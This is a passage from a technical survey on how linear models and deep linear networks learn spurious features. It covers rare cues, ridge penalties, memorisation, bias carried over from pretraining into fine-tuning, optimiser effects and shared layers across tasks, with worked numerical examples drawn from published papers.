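which for the ten examples above gives these values.

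| Ridge strength μ | Response to the rare cue | Response to the shared core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

A moderate penalty shrinks the weight on the core feature, which leaves more of the label for the model to fit using the spurious feature. A very heavy penalty shrinks both weights.

### Rare patterns in trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested how few examples a neural network needs to learn a spurious feature. They used MNIST (60,000 small images of digits), Fashion (60,000 small images of clothing) and CIFAR10 (50,000 colour photographs). The spurious features were seven patterns, including small patches and fields of random pixels, which they added to between one and several thousand images in a chosen class.

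For the brightest random field, one to three examples were enough to increase the share of test images that the pattern affected. The increase between zero and three examples was significant on all three datasets and for both classes tested. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

They found the same effect with a natural cue. They used NICO++, a set of photographs labelled with an object and a context. They removed all training images with one context, such as autumn, and then put back ten from a single class. In five of nine trials, the network then assigned significantly more test images with that context to that class.

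The solved model predicts that a few examples can be enough to learn a strong cue, and that longer patterns are easier to learn. Yang and colleagues measured the average length of the change each pattern makes to an image and how strongly networks learned the pattern. The correlation between the two was 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset. On MNIST, the brightest random field changes an image by a vector of length 15.2, while a typical digit has length about 9.4. If we treat the whole digit as its core part, s² is about 2.6, and the model predicts a response of 0.72 after one example and 0.89 after three.

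Those numbers are only a rough guide. Digits share core features, which should lower the response. The random field overlaps with every digit because neither has negative pixels, whereas the solved model's cue is orthogonal to the core parts. Adding the pattern reduced accuracy even for networks that had never seen it in training. The experiment is therefore consistent with the model on which factors matter, but it doesn't test the formula.

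Yang and colleagues also analysed linear regression with unlimited data. Let γ be the fraction of the chosen class that contains the cue, S and C the lengths of the cue and the core signal, σₛ² and σ_c² the variances around them, and λ the ridge strength. For small γ, their equations give a response to the cue of about

(γ/2) × S²/(σₛ² + λ) × (σ_c² + λ)/(σ_c² + λ + C²)

The last factor is again the part of the label that the core feature does not explain. The published formula has S² there instead of C², apparently by mistake. If the cue looks nearly the same every time it appears, σₛ² is small and the response rises steeply as γ increases from zero.

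Ridge strength appears in both fractions, with opposite effects, so whether it helps depends on the data. In the network experiments, a suitable amount of weight decay reduced learning of the pattern with little loss of accuracy, as did adding random noise to the inputs, but neither eliminated it.

### Counts, fractions and the spread of the data

The solved model depends on the number of examples with the cue, while the formula for unlimited data depends on their fraction. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a result that shows how the two are related. They describe the training data as a set of clusters. A cluster contains a fraction π of the data and has its centre at μ (here a vector, not the ridge strength), and the average variance within clusters is σ² in every direction. If the centres are orthogonal and a linear model minimises squared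 loss, the size of its weight along the direction of a cluster's centre is

π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²)

Multiplying by ‖μ‖ gives the response to the centre, π‖μ‖²/(σ² + π‖μ‖²). If we set π = k/n, ‖μ‖ = s and σ² = 1/n, this becomes ks²/(1 + ks²), which is the response in the solved model. There, σ² is 1/n because the n orthonormal core parts spread a total variance of one evenly over n directions.

The number of training examples containing the cue matters when every new example adds a new direction. If the data have a limited number of directions, σ² approaches a fixed value as n grows, and only the fraction of examples containing the cue matters. For a cue of length 1 in one example out of 60,000, with σ² = 0.001, the response is 0.016. A model with enough capacity to fit each example separately is much more sensitive to rare cues.

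The variance also makes large clusters dominate. Suppose two centres have length 1 and their clusters contain 47.5% and 2.5% of the data. With σ² = 1, the responses are 0.32 and 0.024. With σ² = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, and as σ² approaches zero both approach 1. Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence in a small nonlinear network trained on four clusters. Its decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only if the clusters were spread out.

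Larger clusters also have larger eigenvalues, σ² + π‖μ‖², so training fits them sooner. Lim and colleagues note that the final weight falls as ‖μ‖ becomes large, which they describe as a limitation of using eigenvalues to judge a cue's influence. But predictions depend on the response to the cluster's centre, which keeps rising with ‖μ‖.

Some researchers have blamed shortcut learning on the preference for large margins, and have proposed penalising large responses. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty grows, the decision boundary of a linear model approaches the one that squared loss gives. The larger cluster still has more influence on that boundary, so the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

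In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels matched the directions in which the network learns fastest more closely than the true labels did. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the shortcut labels were chosen by inspecting the network's predictions.

Rescaling the data can remove the advantage of a strong cue. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained on a network's internal representations. The max-margin classifier uses the shortest weight vector that separates the classes by a given margin. A direction in which the data vary widely needs only a small weight, so using it adds little to the vector's length. Whitening removes this advantage by giving all directions equal variance.

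The proof covers data with one core feature, one spurious feature of arbitrary scale and many noise coordinates. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and both features have a standard deviation of 0.1 relative to their size, the limit formulas give a response of 0.97 to the core feature and 0.02 to the spurious feature, whatever the spurious feature's scale. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

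Whitening the data would do almost nothing for the first version of the solved model. When there are enough coordinates, the max-margin classifier on whitened data gives all training inputs responses of equal size, and the solved model already does that. Whitening helps when there is a shared core feature that the model can use instead of the spurious one.

### Ridge strength and the covariance measure

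*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) measures spurious learning by replacing the core part of an input. For a photograph of a boat on blue water, this means replacing the boat with a randomly chosen object and computing the model's response. The measure, 𝒞, is the covariance between this response and the original label. The new object carries no information about that label, so any covariance must come from the background.

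They analyse linear regression with d core coordinates and d spurious ones, where the label is a linear function of the core coordinates plus noise. Without a ridge penalty and with more than 2d examples, the data determine all the weights, and least squares recovers the true ones apart from errors due to noise. The average of 𝒞 over the label noise is therefore exactly zero. The solved model, by contrast, has n examples in n + 1 dimensions, so many weight vectors fit its labels. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest, which uses the cue.

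With a ridge penalty, 𝒞 is no longer zero. For large n and d it is close to a formula that depends on the covariance matrix of the data and on an effective ridge strength τ, which grows with the actual ridge strength. In the simplest case there is one core number and one spurious number, each with variance 1, and the label is the core number plus noise. If their correlation is α, the formula reduces to

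𝒞 = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

For α = 0.9, this is 0 at τ = 0, rises to 0.20 at τ = 0.1 and to a peak of 0.28 near τ = 0.44, then falls to 0.07 at τ = 10. The response to the rare cue above rises and falls for the same reason.

Bombari and Mondelli bound 𝒞 in terms of two properties of the cue. One is the largest eigenvalue of the cue's own covariance matrix, which they use as a measure of how simple the cue is. This eigenvalue is large when the cue varies mainly along a few directions, as a uniformly blue or green background does.

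The other is the *Schur complement*, which for Gaussian data is the covariance that remains in the cue once we know the core feature. In the two-number case it is 1 − α², or 0.19. When it is small, the cue is almost a copy of the core feature, and even a slight ridge penalty moves weight between them. For small τ, the bound is proportional to τ times the difference between the two quantities, divided by the Schur complement. In the example with τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.43, about twice the true value.

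A moderate ridge penalty often reduces error on new data from the training distribution by limiting the effect of label noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if there are enough examples and the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the ridge strength with the lowest test error lies in the range where 𝒞 is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore select a model that uses the cue.

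The cue helps on such data. Partly whitening the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 boats and trucks before training lowered 𝒞 and raised the ordinary test error.

The result for zero ridge doesn't carry over to larger models. A two-layer network trained on images showed substantial spurious learning even with almost no penalty. The explanation comes from regression on a very large number of random nonlinear functions of the input. Its predictions provably approach those of linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even if its own penalty is zero. The size of this positive penalty depends on the nonlinearity. In one simulation, it was about 0.05 for tanh, a common choice, and spurious learning was clearly visible. For a nearly linear alternative, it was about 0.005, and 𝒞 was close to zero.

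### Cues that belong to one example

A cue can also have no relation to the label at all, such as a random background that occurs in a single photograph. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, show how a model can still come to associate that background with that photograph's label. Their result covers any model that is linear in a fixed set of features and fits its training data exactly. Adding example x₁ to the training set changes the response to another input x by

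(change at x) = (feature alignment of x with x₁) × (change at x₁)

The *feature alignment* uses what remains of both inputs' features after removing the part that lies in the span of the other training examples' features. It is the inner product of the two remainders, divided by the squared length of x₁'s remainder. The change at x₁, called *stability*, is the error the model would have made on x₁ without training on it.

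If each example in the solved model had its own cue direction, the alignment of the cue alone with its example would have size s²/(1 + s²), and the change at x₁ would have size 1. Their product, s²/(1 + s²), matches the formula for k = 1.

The average squared change at x₁ is the model's test error, so a model that generalises well has little left to memorise. Bombari and Mondelli tested this by surrounding MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with a border of random noise. After training, they blanked out the image and had the model classify the border alone. With more training images, accuracy on new images rose and accuracy on the borders fell. Networks that learn their own features showed the same pattern.

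More data can have the opposite effect when some labels are wrong. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use whatever is peculiar to that example, and a larger dataset has more such examples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that many small weights on irrelevant features can cause errors in linear classifiers when a change in conditions shifts those features together. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, a larger training set improved accuracy on data like the training data but reduced it on shifted data.

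They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with a spurious link between region and label. When half the labels were subject to noise and training fitted all of them, networks with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test set. Without label noise, or when training stopped short of a perfect fit, the two accuracies rose together.

### Geometric and statistical skews

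In an influential earlier explanation, Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a classifier would use the background at all if the core feature determines the label. In their four-point example, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, even when the background nearly always agrees with the label.

Image data differ from the four points. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR10, the weight vector needed to separate the classes by core features gets longer as the number of examples grows. Separating only the exceptions, where background and label disagree, takes a much shorter vector, and the paper calls this gap in length a *geometric skew*. The max-margin classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the background for the majority and core features for the exceptions.

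For a cue with values ±1, the theorem bounds the weight on the cue between 1 − 2√ρ and 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the length needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for all the examples. In the solved model with s = 1, those lengths are √((1 − p)n) and √n. At p = 0.95 the theorem allows any weight from 0.05 to 3.5, and the exact value is close to 0.9, so the theorem shows that the classifier must use the cue but not how much.

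A *statistical skew* comes from frequencies alone. With logistic or exponential loss, gradient descent first increases the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later gradients would correct this, but they become very small as the loss falls. Even on data where the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, the cue's share of the response shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with two copies of each image, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every reversed copy. Duplicates don't affect which classifier has the largest margin, but networks trained on the skewed dataset were more sensitive to changes in the cue. For a linear model trained to zero error with squared loss, the duplicates would have made no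 difference.

### Removing a cue the model already uses

Training on data that can't create a response to a cue can't remove an existing one either. Suppose a linear model already has a large weight along v and we fine-tune it on inputs orthogonal to v. The gradients have no component along v, so that weight changes only through weight decay, which removes very little in a short run.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, make this argument and test it on image networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on them along with the rest of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on other image sets that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to test images then caused more errors than it did in networks originally trained on clean images. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the last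 layer, which amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. It was weaker, but still present, when they retrained the whole network.

Ordinary pretraining had similar effects. Networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with its "tennis ball" class. Adding a yellow circle still changed their predictions after they were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to the circle.

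To remove the cue, the new data have to contain it. Suppose m of the new examples include the cue at strength s, with signs unrelated to their labels. The same calculation as before shows that, apart from a small random term, the fraction of the old response that survives is

1 / (1 + ms²)

Unlearning therefore follows the same law as learning. With s² = 0.01, 100 such examples halve the response and 10,000 remove 99% of it.

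Salman and colleagues tried this remedy by adding the yellow square to the new training images at random, regardless of class. This removed the effect when they retrained the whole network, but only part of it when they retrained just the last layer. In an experiment on faces, the original training had linked being male with being old. They retrained the last layer on equal numbers of men and women, with old and young equally common in both groups, but the link persisted. Under the linear formula, removal can be incomplete if m or s is small, but these experiments don't show whether that was the reason.

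Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases from pretraining. But relatively small changes to the fine-tuning data, made with the cue in mind, corrected these biases, often with almost no loss of performance.

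## Deep linear networks and the influence of the initial weights

When Salman and colleagues retrained every layer of their image networks, the cue from pretraining lost some but not all of its effect. The span argument covers only part of such a network, because only the first layer multiplies the input directly. Later layers multiply the first layer's output, and training can change what they do with it.

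The simplest setting where this matters is a *deep linear network*, whose layers are matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L with no nonlinearity between them. Its response to x is W_L⋯W₂W₁x, so it computes the same kind of function as a linear model. But gradient descent updates the individual matrices rather than their product, so it changes the function differently than it would in a linear model.

### Two sources of response shift

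Let U be the product of all the layers above the first, so that the response is UW₁x. By the chain rule, each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to every row of W₁. At training time t we therefore have

W₁(t) = W₁(0) + AX

where the rows of X are the training inputs and A holds the accumulated coefficients, one column per training input. Subtracting the old response from the new one gives

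response shift at x = U(t)AXx + (U(t) − U(0))W₁(0)x

Like the linear formula, this is exact for any step size and holds with momentum and Muon but not with Adam. Weight decay would add another term.

The *overlap term*, U(t)AXx, has the same form as the sum in the linear model. The entries of Xx are the inner products of x with the training inputs. If the network has one output, their coefficients are the entries a₁, …, aₙ of U(t)A, so the overlap term has size at most ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The term is zero if x is orthogonal to the training data.

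The *inherited term*, (U(t) − U(0))W₁(0)x, can be large even then. The first layer's output for an orthogonal x never changes, but the layers above it now treat that output differently. The term has size at most

‖U(t) − U(0)‖ × ‖W₁(0)x‖

Training a two-layer linear network can change its response to an input orthogonal to the training data, even with only one hidden unit. Suppose the first layer has weights (0.6, 0.8), the second layer multiplies the result by 1, and we train on the single input (1, 0) with label 1.2. A linear model with the same starting weights would end at (1.2, 0.8), so its response to the orthogonal input (0, 1) would stay at 0.8. In the two-layer network, training with small steps raises the first layer's first weight from 0.6 to 0.96 and the second layer's weight from 1 to 1.25. The first layer's second weight stays at 0.8, but the response to (0, 1) rises to 1.25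 × 0.8 = 1.00.

For the nearly orthogonal input (0.1, 0.995), the overlap term is 0.045 and the inherited term is 0.214. The linear model's response would have shifted by 0.06.

Chatterji and Long (2022) prove the facts behind this split in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*. Outside the span of the training inputs, the first layer keeps its initial weights, so the network's off-span map is the upper layers applied to those weights. To bound test error, they bound the size of this whole map rather than the shift at one input. The map's growth is at most proportional to the initial size of the first layer, multiplied by factors for the depth, the size of the data, the size of the layers during training and how slowly the loss falls. If the first layer starts at zero, the off-span map stays at zero.

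Linear networks that exactly fit the training labels all give the same responses on the span of the training inputs, however many layers they have. Depth can therefore change the final responses only through the part of an input outside that span. If the first layer starts small enough, a deep linear network trained to zero squared loss ends close to the solution a linear model reaches when its weights start at zero. The formulas for how much the linear model learns from a spurious feature then apply to the deep network almost unchanged.

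### How far the upper layers can move

Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the squared length of each hidden unit's outgoing weights minus the squared length of its incoming weights stays constant. In the example above, this difference is 1² − (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0 before training. After training it is 1.25² − (0.96² + 0.8²), which is also zero up to rounding.

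The general law, which Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, prove in a few lines, is that the matrix

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

is constant for every pair of neighbouring layers. The gradients of the two layers share most of their factors. As a result, Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ times the rate of change of Wⱼ₊₁ equals the rate of change of Wⱼ times Wⱼᵀ. Adding the transpose of this equation to itself turns each side into the rate of change of one of the two Gram matrices, so their difference can't change.

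A network is *balanced* if all these differences are zero. Neighbouring layers then have the same nonzero singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions, and those directions line up from one layer to the next. If each layer stretches a direction by s, the whole product W = UW₁ stretches it by s^L and the upper layers stretch it by s^(L−1). Measuring a matrix by its largest singular value, we get

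‖U‖ = ‖W‖^((L−1)/L) and ‖W₁‖ = ‖W‖^(1/L)

The inherited term for a balanced network is therefore at most

(‖W(t)‖^((L−1)/L) + ‖W(0)‖^((L−1)/L)) × ‖W(0)‖^(1/L) × ‖x‖

If ‖W‖ grows from 0.0001 to 1 in a two-layer network, this limit is 0.01 for an input of length one. With four layers it is 0.1, because each layer has to start at 0.1 for the product to be 0.0001. Keeping the inherited term small therefore requires a small first layer, not just a starting function close to zero.

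The initial weights also lose influence more slowly in deeper networks as training continues. Under logistic loss, a linear model's response to inputs outside the span of the training data stays constant while its responses within the span grow. In a balanced deep linear network with L layers and overall map W, the response outside the span grows too, and its size relative to ‖W‖ falls only as ‖W‖^(−1/L). Halving this ratio requires ‖W‖ to double with one layer, but to grow about a thousandfold with ten.

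The conservation law holds only approximately with steps of ordinary size, though Cohen and Razin cite analyses that extend many of the results to this case. A network that starts near zero is close to balanced, because the mismatch between layers stays fixed while the layers grow. Ordinary random weights can be far from balanced. For example, a first layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and random weights of size 0.01 has a largest singular value of about 2, so it doesn't start near zero. A better argument for such weights doesn't need balance.

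### Random initial weights

Suppose the entries of W₁(0) are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and x is orthogonal to every training input. Training depends on W₁(0) only through what the first layer outputs for the training inputs. For Gaussian weights, the outputs for orthogonal inputs are statistically independent, so W₁(0)x is independent of the entire training run, including the final U. If the network has one output, the response shift for a given run is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation

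σ ‖U(t) − U(0)‖ ‖x‖

For σ = 0.01, a change in U of length 1 and an input of length 1, the formula gives 0.01. If x is only nearly orthogonal to the training data, the formula applies to the part of x outside the span of the data.

The formula doesn't include the number of hidden units. With 10,000 of them, W₁(0)x has length about 1, and the shift is typically about 0.01, although the worst-case bound would allow a shift of 1. The shift is smaller because the change in U is independent of W₁(0)x, and a random vector in 10,000 dimensions typically has only a hundredth of its length along any direction chosen independently of it.

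This argument assumes that x was chosen without looking at the weights. Suppose the training data leave ℓ dimensions of the input space unused. Someone who knows W₁(0) and the change in U can pick the unit vector in those dimensions for which the response shifts most. That shift is about σ√ℓ ‖U(t) − U(0)‖, so ℓ = 10,000 brings the shift back to 1.

Researchers noticed the cost of leftover initial weights well before these results. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) calls the unused directions a *frozen subspace*. For a linear model with n examples in d dimensions, n < d, and almost no label noise, it gives the test error as approximately

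(variance of true weights + variance of initial weights) × (1 − n/d)

per dimension. Initial weights as large as the true ones therefore double the error, however long training lasts. When there are clearly more examples than dimensions, the initial weights no longer matter. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports the same problem in deep linear networks with too few examples. Its algorithm removes the weights in the frozen subspace, and the final test error then no longer depends on the initial scale.

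Chatterji and Long saw a similar pattern in simulations of three-layer linear networks trained on 100 examples. Test error rose with the initial scale of the first layer and with that of the last layer. When either scale was close to zero, the trained network was close to the shortest linear solution. Their theorem covers only a small first layer with a sufficiently large last layer, and they write that they don't know how to prove the other case in general.

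Small initial weights make training slow to start. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) analyses a two-layer linear network whose weights all start at a tiny scale. At first the weights grow exponentially along the direction given by the correlation between inputs and labels, while every other component stays near its starting size. The loss barely changes until this growth becomes noticeable, and the delay is proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale. Reducing the scale from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore roughly doubles the delay.

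That first direction can also be misleading. In one of their simulations, the inputs varied 21 times as much along one direction as along any other, but the true weights had a component of only 0.3 along it. The correlation between the inputs and the label had a component of 0.99 along it, so a network stopped early would rely almost entirely on that direction. A linear model trained from zero also first moves in that direction.

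### Frozen weights and adversarial examples

When training barely changes a model's response to an input, the response stays close to its initial value, which is arbitrary if the initial weights were random. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that this can make a trained network vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them.

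Their networks use ReLU hidden units, which output zero when their input is negative. The training data lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. Gradient descent trains the first layer, which starts with Gaussian weights of variance 1/d. The second layer's weights stay fixed at size 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. As in the linear case, the first layer's weights along the unused dimensions never change.

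We can estimate the effect from the linear calculation. If k hidden units are active for some input, their second-layer weights form a vector of length √(k/m), so the response changes along the steepest unused direction at a rate of about σ√ℓ × √(k/m). For σ = 1/√d, this rate is √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true rate is at least this value divided by √2, which is about 0.35 when half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused.

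They also prove that moving far enough in one fixed direction flips the sign of the response for every input in the subspace, though the distance required depends on the input. If the response is 1, half the dimensions are unused, and a quarter of the units are both active and have second-layer weights of the opposite sign, that distance is at most 64, regardless of the dimension. An input with a million coordinates of size about 1 has length about 1,000, so the change is small by comparison. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units, and in this example it allows just under 600 units.

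Both remedies shrink the weights that cause the problem. Smaller initial weights reduce the slope in proportion, and a ridge penalty gradually shrinks the frozen weights during training. This shrinkage is helpful here because the responses it removes are random. In experiments with three-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues found that the more they scaled down the first layer's initial weights, the more they had to change an input outside the data subspace to fool the network. The size of the change needed within the subspace hardly differed.

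The theorem requires data that lie exactly in a subspace, and one of these experiments met this requirement by projecting MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions. Unmodified images meet it only roughly. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining directions contain some variation, so training can still move weights slowly along them, as in the earlier example of two near-copies with opposite labels.

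### When the first layer is pretrained

Suppose W₁(0) comes from pretraining and maps an orthogonal input x to a vector of length 1 pointing along the change in U. The response shift is then 1, a hundred times the typical shift with 10,000 random hidden units, although the first layer's output has the same length in both cases.

Such an alignment is likely, because gradient descent builds the changes in the upper layers from the first layer's outputs on the training data. A wide random layer roughly preserves angles, so orthogonal inputs remain nearly orthogonal after it. A pretrained layer need not preserve angles, and this is much of why it is useful. For example, a photograph and a line drawing of a duck may have little in common pixel by pixel, but a good pretrained layer gives them similar outputs. Fine-tuning on photographs then changes the response to drawings, even if the raw images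 are nearly orthogonal.

For a balanced network with one output, we can write the speed of this change explicitly. Let w be the weights of the whole linear map, ŵ the unit vector along w, and g the direction in which gradient descent would move an ordinary linear model. The general formula that Cohen and Razin derive then reduces to

rate of change of w = ‖w‖^(2−2/L) × (g + (L − 1)(g·ŵ)ŵ)

The vector g lies in the span of the training inputs, but ŵ generally doesn't. Whenever training strengthens the existing map, it also strengthens the part of that map outside the span, and this effect grows with depth.

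Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, work out where fine-tuning ends. They assume that the network was balanced before pretraining, that pretraining learned its task perfectly, and that fine-tuning fits linearly independent examples of a second linear task with no error. The final weights are then

w(final) = (‖w(final)‖ / ‖w(0)‖)^((L−1)/L) × w⊥(0) + w*

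where w⊥(0) is the part of the pretrained weights outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs, and w* is the shortest weight vector that fits the new labels.

The proof in the *Supplementary Material* (2021) relies on balance and on the fact that fine-tuning leaves the off-span part of the first layer fixed. In a balanced network with one output, every layer has only one nonzero singular value, equal to ‖w‖^(1/L), so the product of the upper layers scales as ‖w‖^((L−1)/L). The scaling factor in the formula is the ratio of this quantity after fine-tuning to its value before.

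In a linear model the factor is 1. As depth grows without limit, the factor approaches the length of w* divided by the length of the part of the pretrained weights inside the span. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning doubles the response to (1, 0), this ratio is 2.

| Number of layers | Response to (1, 0) after fine-tuning | Response to the orthogonal input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.80 |
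| 1 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.37 |
| Limit of infinite depth | 1.2 | 1.60 |

Whether the extra shift is useful depends on what the orthogonal input contains. If the new task is the old one with all its responses doubled, the correct response to (0, 1) is 1.6, and an infinitely deep network learns this from one example. Shachaf and colleagues confirmed this tendency in networks of moderate depth. In their experiments, the target weights were a multiple of the pretrained weights plus noise, and there were a tenth as many examples as dimensions. Depth made no difference when the multiple was near 1, but as the multiple grew, deeper networks did better than shallower ones.

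If (0, 1) is instead a spurious cue from pretraining, such as the yellow square, depth makes the problem worse. No fine-tuning example contains the cue, yet the response to it rises with the others. Reversing the task doesn't help, because the scaling factor is always positive. If the new label were −1.2, the response to (1, 0) would change sign, but the responses to (0, 1) would be the same as in the table.

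Freezing the first layer prevents learning in this setting. Pretraining on one linear task leaves every row of W₁ a multiple of the same vector w(0), so the first layer passes on only the old response, which the later layers can only rescale. In the experiments, two-layer networks with a frozen first layer learned the new task badly, even when the initial weights were small but not exactly balanced. Shachaf and colleagues suggest starting pretraining from larger weights or pretraining on several tasks, either of which would leave more directions in the first layer.

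Fine-tuning often replaces the last layer, the *head*, with a new one. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compare training the whole network with training only the head in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They prove that, for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, training the whole network gives larger errors outside the span of the training data.

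In our example, suppose the correct weights are (1.2, 1.6), the first layer is still (0.6, 0.8), and the new head starts at 0. Training only the head on (1, 0) raises it to 2, so the response to (0, 1) is 1.6, which is correct. If both layers train, the first layer's first weight grows from 0.6 to 1.18, so the head needs to reach only 1.02 to fit the label. The first layer's second weight stays at 0.8 because training on (1, 0) doesn't change it, so the response to (0, 1) is 0.81, about half the correct value.

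Kumar and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only the head on ten image datasets with changed test conditions. Training the whole network gave higher accuracy on familiar data (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy under the new conditions (59% against 66%). Training only the head lost its advantage when the pretrained features were poor or the change in conditions was small.

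Training the head first and then the whole network did better than doing either alone. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point on familiar data and 10 under the new conditions. In the example, the head reaches 2 before the first layer starts to train, so no error remains to change that layer. The networks in the experiments were nonlinear, but the measurements agreed with this account. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and training the head first reduced both changes by a factor of 10 to 100.

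### Spectral gradient descent

The conservation law that limits U is specific to gradient descent, and other optimisers distribute learning among the layers differently. *Spectral gradient descent*, a simplified version of Muon without momentum, sets every nonzero singular value of each layer's gradient to exactly 1.

In the one-unit network that starts at (0.6, 0.8) with a second-layer weight of 1, the two trained weights now move at equal speed, so their difference, rather than the difference of their squares, stays constant. The response to (0, 1) ends at 1.05 instead of 1.00.

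A larger difference lies in the order of learning. Dragutinović and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or Not to Use Muon*, analyse two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs and tiny initial weights aligned with the data. The task then splits into separate directions, each with a strength s that the network has to learn. Under gradient flow, the learned strength p of each direction follows

rate of change of p = 2p(s − p)

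This gives an S-shaped curve that rises sooner for larger s. Under the spectral version, p equals t² until it reaches s, so all directions grow at the same rate and the one with the smallest s stops growing first.

Suppose a core feature has strength 1, a spurious feature has strength 0.1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.0001. By t = 10, gradient flow has learned the core feature almost completely but less than 1% of the spurious one. Spectral gradient flow finishes learning the spurious feature when it has learned only 10% of the core feature. If we stop training early, gradient flow therefore gives the more reliable model. If the spurious feature is stronger, gradient flow learns it first, and spectral gradient flow gives the more reliable model.

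Dragutinović and Ranganath tested this with MNIST digits and a small convolutional network. Every training image contained one altered pixel whose position revealed the class. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon all eventually relied on the pixel, and their accuracy on images without it fell. Before that decline, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than the other two. But when the pixel's intensity was above about 3.5, gradient descent did worse than both, while Muon's peak hardly fell.

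Muon had the advantage in an earlier experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, which Dragutinović and Ranganath discuss, where it learned to recognise digits fastest. The spurious feature was the colour of the digits, present in 99% of the images. Colour was the stronger feature in that data, which may explain the different result. The theory covers only linear networks, so it applies to either experiment only by analogy.

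The same bias toward strong directions can help a network learn structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network connected seven input sources to seven output destinations through one hidden layer, and every combination of source and destination required the same underlying mapping. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent also gave correct outputs for the other 35, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest.

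## Training on several tasks with shared layers

A single weight matrix could not have produced the correct outputs for the 35 untrained combinations in the routing experiment. Each combination would have had its own block of weights, and training would have left those 35 blocks at their initial values. The network with a hidden layer could produce the correct outputs because all the combinations shared that layer. A shared hidden layer can have the same effect when one network learns several tasks, and it changes which inputs count as orthogonal to the training data.

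### Separate weights keep tasks separate

Suppose a linear model has a weight matrix with one row per task, so its task B response to an input x is w_B·x, where w_B is task B's row. If the loss is a sum of separate losses for each task, every gradient step changes w_B by a weighted sum of the inputs that have a task B label. The earlier bounds therefore apply to each row on its own. Training does not change the task B response to an input orthogonal to task B's training inputs, even if that input is one of task A's training examples.

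### A table with one missing label

Suppose the input e₁ = (1, 0) represents a close-up of a duck and the orthogonal input e₂ = (0, 1) represents an empty lake. Both inputs have a label for task A, but only e₁ has one for task B.

| | e₁ (duck) | e₂ (empty lake) |
|---|---|---|
| Task A: is this at a lake? | 1 | 1 |
| Task B: is this a waterbird? | 1 | no label |

A single-layer model that starts from zero fits the three labels and gives a response of 0 in the missing cell.

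Now put one hidden unit between the inputs and the outputs. Let its incoming weights be w₁ and w₂ and its outgoing weights a for task A and b for task B. The four responses are aw₁, aw₂, bw₁ and bw₂, so the last one always equals

(bw₁)(aw₂) / (aw₁)

If the other three equal 1, so does the fourth. The network classifies the empty lake as a waterbird, although task B's data contained no lakes.

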